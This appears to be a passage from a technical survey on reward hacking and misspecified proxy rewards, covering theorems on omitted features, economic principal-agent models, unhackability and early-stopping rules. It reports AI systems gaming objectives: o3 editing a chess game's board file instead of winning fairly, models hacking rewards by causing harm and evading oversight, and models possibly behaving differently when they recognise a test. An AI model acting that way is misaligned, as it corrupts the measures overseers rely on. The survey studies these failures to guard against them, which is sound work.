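But nine hand-built cases can't establish a rate. If the five failures had been spread at random among the nine proxies, there would be a one-in-six chance that at most one fell among the four with wrong weights. The researchers also chose how wrong to make each weight, and a lighter penalty on acceleration might have turned a harmless reward into a harmful one.

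The number of failures among rewards with wrong weights is also uncertain. In a separate experiment on training time, Pan and colleagues trained an agent on an Atari reward that penalised jerky movement too lightly. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, but the true reward fell with further training. This appears to be a proxy that their summary lists as harmless. If it counts as a failure, two of the four rewards with wrong weights failed, and the contrast with faulty features is even weaker.

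The exception among the feature faults also comes from Riverraid, where the player flies a plane over a river and scores points by shooting enemies. The proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive and penalised it for shooting, the most obvious way to earn points, while the true reward was the game's own score. But the game also gives points for passing checkpoints. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so their true reward rose. A proxy with the wrong features can be harmless if the easiest way to satisfy it also serves the goal.

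The trend across network sizes was harmless, but a few agents exploited this reward. They found a bug that stops the plane at the start of the level while the game continues, so they stayed alive without shooting or moving.

### Capability and exploitation

Krakovna and colleagues had warned that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate exploit in a slightly faulty reward, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and end up closer to what the designer wanted. Pan and colleagues' results fit this warning. A network too small to learn to stop on the slip road merged instead, and earned a higher true reward. Finer control had a similar effect to a larger network. When the traffic policy could choose its acceleration in smaller steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell.

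Sudden shifts make such failures hard to predict from tests on smaller agents. Pan and colleagues tried to detect them by comparing each policy's choices with those of a smaller, trusted policy. They scored detectors on a scale where guessing gets 50%. One detector scored 88% on the epidemic task but only 57% on the traffic task whose reward measured speed near the merge. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task.

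Later results with language models are less uniform. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, told models to win a chess game against Stockfish, an engine far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. The earlier and weaker o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. The models were following an instruction, not training on a reward, but the setup had a familiar fault, because the file that stored the board served as the record of who was winning, and o3 could edit it.

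*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* compares more models, all released by the end of 2025, on tasks where they could hack the reward only by causing serious harm and evading oversight. Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini did so on more than half of the tasks. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and three Claude models (3.5 Sonnet, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) did so on fewer than a tenth. The rates do not follow capability, since the low group includes an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the high group includes Gemini 3 Pro. Some models may have scored low because they recognised that they were being tested.

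The same researchers also trained models on examples of mild reward hacking. Reward hacking then spread to other tasks more in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The more capable model did behave worse here, but it had first been trained to hack.

In Pan and colleagues' simulations, agents generally used any exploit they could find and gain from, because they were trained only on the proxy reward. A language model also brings habits from other training to each new task. *Why do models task game* finds that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends partly on its beliefs about whether anyone is overseeing it, how capable the grader is, and whether partial success earns points. The features of a reward still determine which exploits would increase the reward, but they don't fully determine which ones a language model uses.

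## When does an omitted feature cost more than the optimisation gains?

An agent that neglects something people value can still leave them better off. One of Pan and colleagues' Atari rewards had the wrong features, yet larger networks trained on it earned higher true scores. An omission does net harm when people lose more from the decline in the omitted feature than they gain from the improvements the agent makes in return. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out conditions under which this eventually happens.

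### A world with a shared limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world by L numbers, s₁ to s_L, one for each feature a person values. The person's utility U(s), which is the true reward in this model, rises whenever any feature rises. The features draw on shared resources, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every feature. Feature i cannot fall below a floor bᵢ. Once an agent has used up the spare resources, so that C(s) = 0, it can raise one feature only by lowering another.

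The person gives the agent a proxy that scores only J of the L features (J < L) and rises with each one it scores. The agent changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, and brings the proxy as close as it can to its highest possible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the agent's path, so their results don't depend on a particular training algorithm.

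Theorem 1 describes where such an agent ends up. If the state converges to a point s*, then

s*ₖ = bₖ for every omitted feature k.

At s*, where the proxy is highest, every omitted feature must be at its floor. If one were above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a scored feature, which would raise the proxy.

Russell's warning about extreme values applies to every omitted feature in this model because the shared limit connects them to the scored features. But Theorem 1 does not show that the person ends up worse off, since gains in the scored features may outweigh losses in the omitted ones.

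### A recommender system in numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers score only revenue and engagement. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the example, utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell. It eventually fell below its starting value whichever two features the proxy scored.

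As a simple numerical example, suppose that no feature can fall below 0 and that the system starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), with diversity and well-being high, as they might be if it ranked posts by date. The squares add up to 80, which leaves some of the resource unused. The agent uses that first, then lowers diversity and well-being equally to make room for more revenue and engagement.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | Utility |
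|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 each | 6 each | 4 | 16 |
| Spare resource used up | 3.7 each | 6 each | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| All four equal | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting utility | 7 each | 1 each | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility starts to fall because the resource limit applies to the squares of the features, so each further unit of a feature uses more resources than the last. When all four features are at 5, giving up a little diversity frees enough resources for an equal gain in revenue. At (7, 7, 1, 1), it frees enough for only a seventh as much. Giving up the last unit of both omitted features adds 0.14 to the proxy and takes 1.86 off utility, but an engineer who watched only the proxy would see improvement throughout.

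### When the loss has no limit

The recommender's loss stops at 1.9 because diversity and well-being cannot fall below 0. Theorem 2 covers worlds where an omitted feature can fall much further. Its condition is that for every level of utility u, the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Anyone who keeps moving in one direction eventually reaches a state that is either unaffordable or worth less than u. The floors play no part in this condition.

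Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition is equivalent to the following statement. For any utility level u, any continuous proxy that rises with the features it scores but omits at least one, and any omitted feature k, there is a number B such that an agent that maximises the proxy drives utility to u or lower whenever the floor bₖ is below B.

The proof extends the argument for Theorem 1. Among the feasible states worth at least u, one has the highest proxy value, by compactness. From that state the agent can still lower feature k a little and raise a scored feature, provided k is above its floor. The new state has a higher proxy value than any feasible state worth at least u, so an agent that keeps increasing the proxy towards its maximum must end up in states worth less than u.

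The recommender can't show this unlimited loss, because the square of a negative number is positive, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a simpler example that can. The world has two features, happiness x and beauty y. Utility is x + y, the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy scores only happiness. If beauty can't fall below 0, the agent ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at 0. If the floor were −100, the agent would destroy another 100 units of beauty to raise happiness to about 4.32, a gain of less than a tenth of a unit.

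Trades do not always get worse like this. In another of Neth's examples, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, utility is x + 2y, and the proxy scores only y. Each unit of x the agent gives up yields one unit of y, which is worth twice as much, no matter how many trades it has already made. The compactness condition fails, and optimising y alone does no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem therefore depends on something, such as diminishing returns or rising costs, that eventually turns a good trade into a bad one.

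### Floors and starting points

Neth argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because a high floor can prevent the harm. If the world of happiness and beauty starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, the agent ends at about 4.25 and the person gains a little. Likewise, if the recommender starts at (2, 2, 2, 2), with a utility of 8, it still raises utility to 14.1 while completely neglecting diversity and well-being.

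The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes any utility with a lower limit. Rescaling utility to lie between 0 and 1, without changing the ranking of states, makes the condition fail. Yet the agent still ends in the same state, and that state is still worse than the same alternatives.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. By Theorem 1, if the condition holds, an agent that converges leaves the person worse off than at the start. The condition resembles Amodei and colleagues' suggestion that the existing state of a room may already reflect what people want.

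Actual Balance guarantees harm, but harm can also occur without it. The recommender that starts at (2, 2, 6, 6) does not satisfy Actual Balance, because a state with no well-being and 5.8 of everything else has a utility of 17.3, which is more than the starting utility of 16. The person still ends up worse off, because the agent also eliminates diversity. A more direct check is to compare the starting utility with that of the best state in which all the omitted features are at their floors. Here, the starting utility is 16 and the best such state has a utility of 14.1.

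Neth also distinguishes two measures of the damage. The recommender ends with utility 1.9 below where it started and 5.9 below the best possible state. If the designers could measure everything and write down the full utility while losing less than 5.9 in utility, they would do better to do so than to optimise the proxy to the end.

### A complete list with poor weights

Omitting a feature is the same as giving it a weight of zero, the extreme case of underweighting, so listing every feature does not remove the problem entirely. Suppose the recommender's proxy scores all four features but gives revenue and engagement ten times the weight of diversity and well-being. The agent ends near (7.0, 7.0, 0.7, 0.7), with a utility of 15.5, which is below the starting value of 16. If the weights differ only by a factor of two, utility ends at 19.0.

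Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a general version for worlds where the features are bounded. An agent maximises a proxy that rises with every feature the person values but may trade them off differently than the person would. The agent ends up in a state where no feature can rise without another falling. If any such state has a utility of η or less, some proxy of this kind will lead the agent there. The recommender has such a state at (10, 0, 0, 0), where utility is only 10.

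This result shows that harmful proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show how likely training is to produce one. In the recommender, moderately wrong weights still leave a gain, but omitting two features turns that gain into a loss.

### Changing the list as the world changes

The designers of the recommender could have scored the same two features and still done well if they had stopped in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain why with a quantity they call sensitivity:

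sensitivity of feature i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

This is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on feature i. For the recommender it equals 1/(2sᵢ), so at the start it is 1/4 for revenue and engagement and 1/12 for diversity and well-being. Moving resources towards revenue and engagement therefore increases utility. When every feature reaches 5, all four sensitivities are 1/10 and moving resources no longer increases utility. After that, diversity and well-being have the higher sensitivities, so optimising the proxy lowers utility by moving resources away from them.

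Theorem 3 gives a rule for choosing the features. The person picks the J features with the highest sensitivities at the current state and scores them as the true utility would if the other features stayed fixed. Within some region around that state, an efficient agent that raises the proxy then also raises true utility. The person has to choose new features or stop the agent before it leaves that region. If the agent changes the world slowly enough between reviews, the person can repeat these steps and gain true utility each time, until the J + 1 most sensitive features are equally sensitive.

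An "efficient" agent wastes nothing, so it lowers diversity only when this allows more revenue or engagement, as in the path through the table. Without this assumption, the agent might move from (2, 2, 6, 6) to (2.01, 2, 0, 6), which would raise the proxy by 0.01 and lower utility by nearly 6. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that no incomplete proxy is safe against an agent that can behave like this. The most the person can guarantee is a gain of zero, by switching the agent off at once.

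If the agent could instead hold diversity and well-being at 6, utility would rise to 19.5 and stay there. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect a long and unknown list of features to be difficult to protect.

Neth objects that the person can change the proxy only if they can measure every feature that might come to matter. Someone who can do that has less need of a proxy. This is a serious difficulty for features that nobody knows how to measure. It matters less for features that are expensive to measure continuously but can be checked occasionally, such as community well-being in a yearly survey.

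### Workers paid for measurable tasks

Economists have studied a similar problem in incomplete contracts, which do not specify what should happen in every circumstance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that reward functions are incomplete for comparable reasons: designers make errors, some values are hard to measure, and engineering is expensive. Changing the proxy as the world changes is like renegotiating a contract.

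*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines how an employer should pay a worker who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. It begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in favour of whatever the tests covered. The paper also mentions a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave students answers to statewide tests to improve her own performance rating.

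In one model, a homeowner hires a contractor who can shift effort freely between finishing on time and paying attention to detail. The homeowner can measure only whether the work finishes on time, but a job done with no attention to detail is worth nothing. The best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, because any bonus would draw all the contractor's effort towards finishing on time.

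This solution depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people will do some work without a bonus. A robot trained only on its reward has no such willingness, so it would learn nothing from a constant reward.

The harm need not arise when the tasks help each other. Tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other more costly to the worker, and complements if it makes it less costly. Suppose an employer can measure only task 1. Leaving aside the worker's dislike of risk, the best rate of pay for that task is

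α = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. C₁₂ measures how much harder further effort on task 2 becomes as the worker puts more effort into task 1, and C₂₂ measures how much harder it becomes as the worker puts more into task 2 itself. The worker reduces effort on task 2 by C₁₂/C₂₂ for each unit added to task 1, so α is the net value of that unit to the employer.

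Suppose both tasks are worth 1. If each unit of effort on task 1, the measurable task, takes half a unit away from task 2, the best reward rate for task 1 is 0.5. If it instead adds half a unit of effort on task 2, the best rate is 1.5, so the employer should reward task 1 more strongly than if the tasks were unrelated. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model leaves out this second case, because raising one feature while the others stay the same always uses more of the shared resource.

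Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) studies a related strategy for language models. In its setup, a designer can reward only features that are coarser than the outputs, so a language model can produce some outputs that no such reward will elicit. Giving several copies of the model different rewards and combining their outputs can sometimes overcome this limitation.

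### Effort on what the evaluation misses

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economic model to AI systems. They argue that any optimised agent will put too little effort into whatever its evaluation does not measure, and that more tools make this worse. They start from five premises, which they consider undeniable:

1. The quality of an answer or a piece of work has N dimensions, with N at least 2.
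2. The evaluation has only K dimensions, with K less than N.
3. The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide among the dimensions.
5. With T tools that work together, there are at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions, where α is the fraction of pairs of tools that interact.

The argument also needs an assumption about how the agent divides its effort. Wang and Huang assume that it behaves as if it were maximising Σ w̃ᵢ gᵢ(eᵢ), where eᵢ is the effort spent on dimension i and gᵢ turns that effort into quality, with diminishing returns. The effective weights w̃ᵢ are

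w̃ᵢ = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation measures dimension i,

w̃ᵢ = (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not.

Here wᵢ is the true importance of dimension i and rᵢ is its weight in the reward. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to values the agent has already absorbed. The (1 − λ) part plays the same role as the willingness to work without a bonus in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

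The distortion index, Dᵢ = w̃ᵢ/wᵢ, is the effective weight divided by the true weight. It is 1 − λ for every unmeasured dimension and higher for every measured one. Total effort is fixed, so the agent moves effort away from the unmeasured dimensions, and the work is worth less than it could be.

Suppose two dimensions are equally important, quality on each is the square root of the effort put into it, and the agent has 10 units of effort. The ideal split is 5 and 5. If the evaluation measures only the first dimension, with r₁ = w₁ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the effective weights are 1 and 0.5, and the agent puts 8 units into the first dimension and 2 into the second. The work is then worth 4.24 instead of 4.47, about 5% less.

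Wang and Huang propose computing the index before deployment to predict what a model will overdo. For instance, if raters struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but pleasing one, the reward will overweight user satisfaction relative to accuracy, and the model will flatter its users.

They also state, incorrectly, that an index above 1 means too much effort and an index below 1 too little. Whether a dimension receives too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other dimensions. In the example, the measured dimension has an index of exactly 1 and receives 8 units instead of 5. If r₁ fell to 0.8, the dimension's index would be 0.9, and it would still receive about 7.6 units.

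### Does effort on one dimension help another?

Each gᵢ depends only on the effort spent on its own dimension, so the model excludes cases where effort on one dimension also improves another. Wang and Huang acknowledge that careful reasoning can improve both accuracy and coherence, so effort on a measured dimension could also improve an unmeasured one. They maintain that some under-investment in the unmeasured dimension remains as long as the connection is imperfect, but they do not prove it.

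A change to the example shows that the claim can fail. Suppose each unit of effort on accuracy improves coherence as much as half a unit spent on coherence directly, so the connection is imperfect. The ideal is still to spend all 10 units on accuracy. An agent with effective weights of 1 and 0.5 does that, so coherence is no lower than in the ideal even though no one measures it. If the benefit to coherence is only a fifth of a unit, the ideal is to spend about 3 units on coherence, but the agent spends none and coherence falls short again. Whether an omission matters therefore depends on how strongly the dimensions reinforce each other, which Wang and Huang's premises don't specify.

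### Do tools outrun the evaluation?

Wang and Huang's fifth premise is that the number of dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. For example, a coding agent might feed a search tool's output into a program, and someone would have to check that step as well as each tool. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the measured share K/N tends to zero.

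The conclusion follows if a fixed fraction of all pairs of tools interact. Wang and Huang defend this assumption by arguing that tools that never interact would give an agent no advantage over single tools. But each tool might interact with only a few others, however many there are in total. The table assumes that the evaluation measures two dimensions for every tool.

| Tools | Dimensions if every pair interacts | Share measured | Dimensions if each tool works with four others | Share measured |
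|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 36% | 30 | 67% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 4% | 300 | 67% |

A single score can be a good one if it takes in every dimension of the work. The true value of the work, Σ wᵢqᵢ, is itself a single number, and an agent that maximised it would divide its effort ideally. Wang and Huang argue that having one evaluator score the whole result would leave almost everything uncontrolled, because a single score has only one dimension. But how much a score leaves uncontrolled depends on what goes into it.

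The loss also need not grow as the share of measured dimensions falls. Wang and Huang's proof that reward hacking becomes more severe without limit relies on a link between coverage and loss that they never establish. If the square-root example is extended and each reward weight still equals the true weight, the loss is 5.7% with 55 equally important dimensions but only 1.7% with 5,050. It falls because nearly all the dimensions in the larger case are unmeasured, so the agent treats nearly all of them alike.

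The result reverses if the designers raise the reward weights so that their total keeps pace with the total importance of all the dimensions. The loss then grows from 17% to 62%. As a direct test, Wang and Huang suggest giving the same model more tools and checking whether quality falls on dimensions that the evaluation omits, but they leave such experiments to future work.

### Neglect and catastrophe

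In Wang and Huang's model, an agent can withhold effort but cannot destroy anything, because quality on each dimension starts at zero and never goes below it. In the two-dimension example, even an agent that cared only about the evaluation would spend all 10 units on the measured dimension and produce work worth 3.16, or 71% of the ideal, while an employer with no agent would have nothing. The agent in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can leave things worse than having no agent, because the omitted features already exist and it can use them up.

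A coding agent that deletes a company's backups to free disk space takes away something the company already had, which is different in practice from neglecting to write useful documentation. Wang and Huang do discuss agents that actively damage the evaluation itself by producing work that is harder to assess. They conjecture that this begins above some threshold of capability.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines an outcome as catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is the best value that a policy, such as an untrained neural network, can be expected to achieve without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a coding agent for a power grid at this baseline would do nothing useful, and people would go on running the grid as before. The other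 baseline is much lower and comes from a very capable agent that optimises an objective unrelated to what the designer wants.

By this standard, the 5% loss in Wang and Huang's model is not a catastrophe, since the agent still does much better than nothing. The recommender ends at 14.1, below its starting point of 16, and whether that counts as a catastrophe depends on the threshold. The loss of 100 units of beauty is the kind of outcome the definition is meant to cover.

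Marklund and colleagues note that most known examples of reward hacking are benign. They prove, under conditions they regard as natural, that almost any fixed objective based on outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces something valuable. For the recommender, the right limit would stop the agent at a utility of 20. But the proxy rises smoothly through that point, so a designer who sees only the proxy cannot tell when the agent has reached it.

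## Can a simplified reward ever be safe to optimise?

A designer who cannot tell when to stop training would like the true return never to fall when a change of policy raises the proxy return. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and true reward with this property unhackable. A single policy change that raises the proxy return but lowers the true return makes the pair hackable, so whether a simplified reward is safe to optimise depends on the environment and the set of policies considered.

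Two kinds of proxy pass this test without being much use. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same return, so it never rises. An equivalent proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, so it simplifies nothing that matters. Skalse and colleagues asked what lies between them, and they were especially interested in proxies that only blur the true reward. They call a proxy a simplification if it meets three conditions:

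- When the true reward ranks one policy above another, the proxy ranks them the same way or ties them.
- When the true reward ties two policies, so does the proxy.
- The proxy ties at least one pair that the true reward separates.

### Three rooms to clean

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its return is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans.

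| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | Any rise in the proxy is worth at least 1, and losing the kitchen costs only 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic outscores the other two rooms by 1 to 0, but is worth 1 against their 2 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Even the two least valuable rooms, worth 2.5, beat the kitchen |
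| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen by 2 to 1, but are worth 2.5 against 3 |

The proxy in the third row is a simplification. The proxy in the first row is safe, but it is not a simplification because it ranks the attic above the kitchen, although the owner values them equally.

These cases give Skalse and colleagues the intuition that a designer can leave details out if together they matter less than any single detail that stays in. But they warn that they found no simple rule for safe omission, and a small change to the example shows why. Suppose the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 0.8, and the proxy omits only the kitchen. The kitchen is worth less than either of the other rooms, so the omission fits the intuition. Yet a robot that switches from the attic and kitchen to the bedroom alone raises its proxy return from 1 to 1.5 and lowers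 its true return from 1.8 to 1.5.

If the proxy values the remaining rooms correctly, it is safe to optimise only if the total value of the rooms it omits is no larger than the smallest gap between two different proxy scores. Here that gap is 0.5, the difference between the attic and the bedroom. Adding features can shrink the gap. If the proxy also scored a hallway worth 1.7, the smallest gap would fall to 0.2, so the designer could safely omit less.

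Scoring every room equally also becomes riskier in a bigger house. Suppose ten rooms have values spread evenly from 1 to 2. The five least valuable are worth 6.1 in total and the four most valuable 7.3, but equal scoring gives the five a higher score.

### Random policies

The proxy in the first row is safe when the robot follows a fixed plan, but it becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen every day has a proxy score of 0 and a true return of 1. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, has an average proxy score of 0.5 and an average true return of 0.5. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy score and lowers the true return. Adjusting the probabilities can make the gap between two proxy scores arbitrarily small, so no omission is small enough to be safe.

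Merging similar states causes the same trouble. Skalse and colleagues imagine an agent on a line where the true reward follows a bell curve, while the proxy is a step function, with one value near the peak and a lower one further out. The step looks like a harmless rounding of the curve. For illustration, take three neighbouring positions on one side of the peak:

| Position | True reward | Proxy reward |
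|---|---|---|
| A, just off the step | 0.04 | 0 |
| B, just on the step | 0.32 | 1 |
| C, nearer the peak | 0.88 | 1 |

The proxy never ranks two positions in the wrong order. But an agent at B that tosses a coin to decide whether to move to A or C has an average true reward of 0.46 and an average proxy reward of 0.5. If it learns to stay at B instead, the proxy reward doubles and the true reward falls to 0.32. This happens because the proxy gives B and C the same score, so it doesn't count what the agent gains by moving from B to C.

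### Why only equivalent rewards pass

Skalse and colleagues' main theorem is that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent or at least one of them is trivial. The theorem assumes nothing about the environment except that it has finitely many states and actions, whereas the resource model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell needed trades that eventually turn bad.

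The reason is that the return is linear in the visit counts. Each reward can be drawn as an arrow in the space of visit counts, keeping only the part that lies along directions in which policies can differ. Shifting the visit counts by v changes the return by the dot product of v and the arrow. Scale the two arrows to length 1 and call them u and u′. If they point in different directions, take v = u − u′. Then

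u·v = 1 − u·u′ > 0 and u′·v = u·u′ − 1 < 0,

so the shift raises one return and lowers the other. A policy that gives every action some probability has room to make a small shift in any of these directions. Only arrows that point the same way escape, and those rank all policies alike.

A proxy that omits a feature is therefore hackable whenever the omission changes how any two policies rank. The theorem still holds if the designer considers only policies within a small distance of the best return, or only policies that nearly always take the same action in each state, because both sets still allow small changes to a policy in every direction.

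### Finite sets of policies

In a finite set of policies, such as the eight fixed cleaning plans or all the deterministic policies of a finite problem, a small change to one policy may not produce another policy in the set. Skalse and colleagues prove that for such sets, every reward has a useful unhackable proxy. If we gradually turn the true reward's arrow until it points backwards, some pair of policies must tie before any pair swaps places. A proxy at that first tie ranks as equal some policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it doesn't reverse the order of any pair.

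The original theorem required only two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this is not enough. With only two policies, the first tie gives every policy the same value, so the proxy is trivial. The same happens with more policies if their visit counts all lie on one straight line. The proof works once the theorem excludes these cases.

This result is of limited help to a designer because the construction starts from the true reward. The designer also has little choice about which distinctions to drop. In a problem with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that any reward that gives three of the policies equal value also gives the fourth that value.

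*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shrinks the set to two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under a repaired proxy. It proves that the repaired proxy and the true reward are unhackable on this pair, meaning that if the best policy scores strictly higher than the reference under the repaired proxy, it scores at least as high as the reference under the true reward. The guarantee does not cover intermediate policies reached during training.

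### A hackable reward may never be hacked

A simplified reward is hackable if it scores one policy above another that is truly better, however unlikely training is to move from the better policy to the worse one. Suppose cleaning three rooms is truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3 points, with the kitchen worth 3, but the simplified reward scores every room equally. This reward is hackable, yet a robot that maximises it cleans all three rooms, which also earns the most true reward. During training, the robot might switch from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the other two rooms, temporarily losing half a point of true reward.

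Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict. A behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return matters little if training would never find it. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. Simple behaviours of this kind matter more, because an agent might show them early in training and win its designer's trust before the true return falls. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting only reversals larger than some tolerance ε, or weighting each reversal by how likely training is to produce it.

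*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the first suggestion to errors in an agent's model of where its actions lead. With rewards between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 1 and modelled transition probabilities off by at most 0.01, the paper's formula rules out reversals larger than the tolerance for planning horizons, 1/(1 − γ), of up to 11 steps.

A similar bound for rewards is easy to derive. If the proxy and the true reward never differ by more than c in any state, their returns differ by at most c/(1 − γ), so no reversal can exceed that amount in both returns. When the proxy omits a feature, this bound is often too large to be useful. If the true reward subtracts 50 for a broken vase, the proxy ignores the vase, and γ is 0.9, the bound is 500. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) similarly criticise definitions that limit the difference in every state, because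 in many realistic cases the proxy is wildly wrong in some states.

### Stopping early

Even if nearly every proxy is hackable, a designer can limit how much an agent optimises it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) represent rewards as vectors and measure a proxy's error by the angle between its vector and the true reward's. An angle of zero means the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

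As long as the angle between the proxy and true rewards is below 90°, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true return. But the visit counts that policies can produce form a region with flat faces, and training eventually reaches one. It then has to move along the face, in a direction that still raises the proxy return but may lower the true return. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the true return tends to fall late in training.

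This picture leads to a stopping rule. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the rewards is at most θ, and training is now moving at an angle φ to the proxy's arrow. The true arrow could be another θ away, so the true return may be falling once φ + θ exceeds 90°. The designer cannot see the true arrow but can work out φ from how quickly the proxy return rises. The rule is to stop when

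(rise in proxy return) / (distance moved in visit counts) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's arrow).

With θ = 30°, training stops when the proxy return is rising at less than half its maximum rate, regardless of how high the return is.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated problems. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule, but never fell when the rule was used. However, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. This is because the rule stops early enough to be safe for every true reward within the angle θ, and most of those would have kept rising.

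The designer also has to supply θ. If the real angle is larger than θ, the guarantee fails. This can happen when the reward leaves out a feature that nobody thought of.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues observe that designers usually pick a proxy that correlates with the goal under ordinary behaviour. For example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes while people drive normally. The researchers therefore require only that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r over the states and actions of a reference policy. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true return than the reference policy. The proxy itself is hackable if any policy that is optimal for it earns a lower true return than the reference policy.

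To see how this differs from the definition of Skalse and colleagues, suppose the reference robot tosses a coin for each room.

| True values | Proxy values | Correlation | Reference robot's true return | Worst true return among the proxy's best policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.82 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.58 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.91 | 2.75 | 5.5 |

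Only the one-room proxy is hackable in this sense. Equal scoring no longer counts as hackable, because this definition depends on where optimisation ends rather than whether a bad step exists.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the true return. The proxy can be split into a part that follows the true reward and a leftover part that is uncorrelated with it. Optimisation may raise the proxy through the leftover alone, but only by changing how often the agent visits different states. The bound is

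(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Gains are relative to the reference policy, and each σ is the standard deviation of a reward under that policy. χ² measures how far the new policy's visit frequencies are from the reference policy's. It is the ratio of the new frequency to the reference frequency for each state-action pair, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1.

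Under the two-room proxy, a robot might always clean the attic and bedroom but still toss a coin for the kitchen. Each of its two plans is then four times as common as before, so χ² is 3. The proxy gain is 1.41 standard deviations and the penalty is 1, which guarantees a true gain of at least 0.44. The actual gain is 1. If the robot stops cleaning the kitchen altogether, χ² rises to 7, the penalty exceeds the proxy gain, and a true gain is no longer guaranteed. The same happens if it always cleans the kitchen, although that would be best for the owner, because the penalty rises with any change in behaviour, good or bad.

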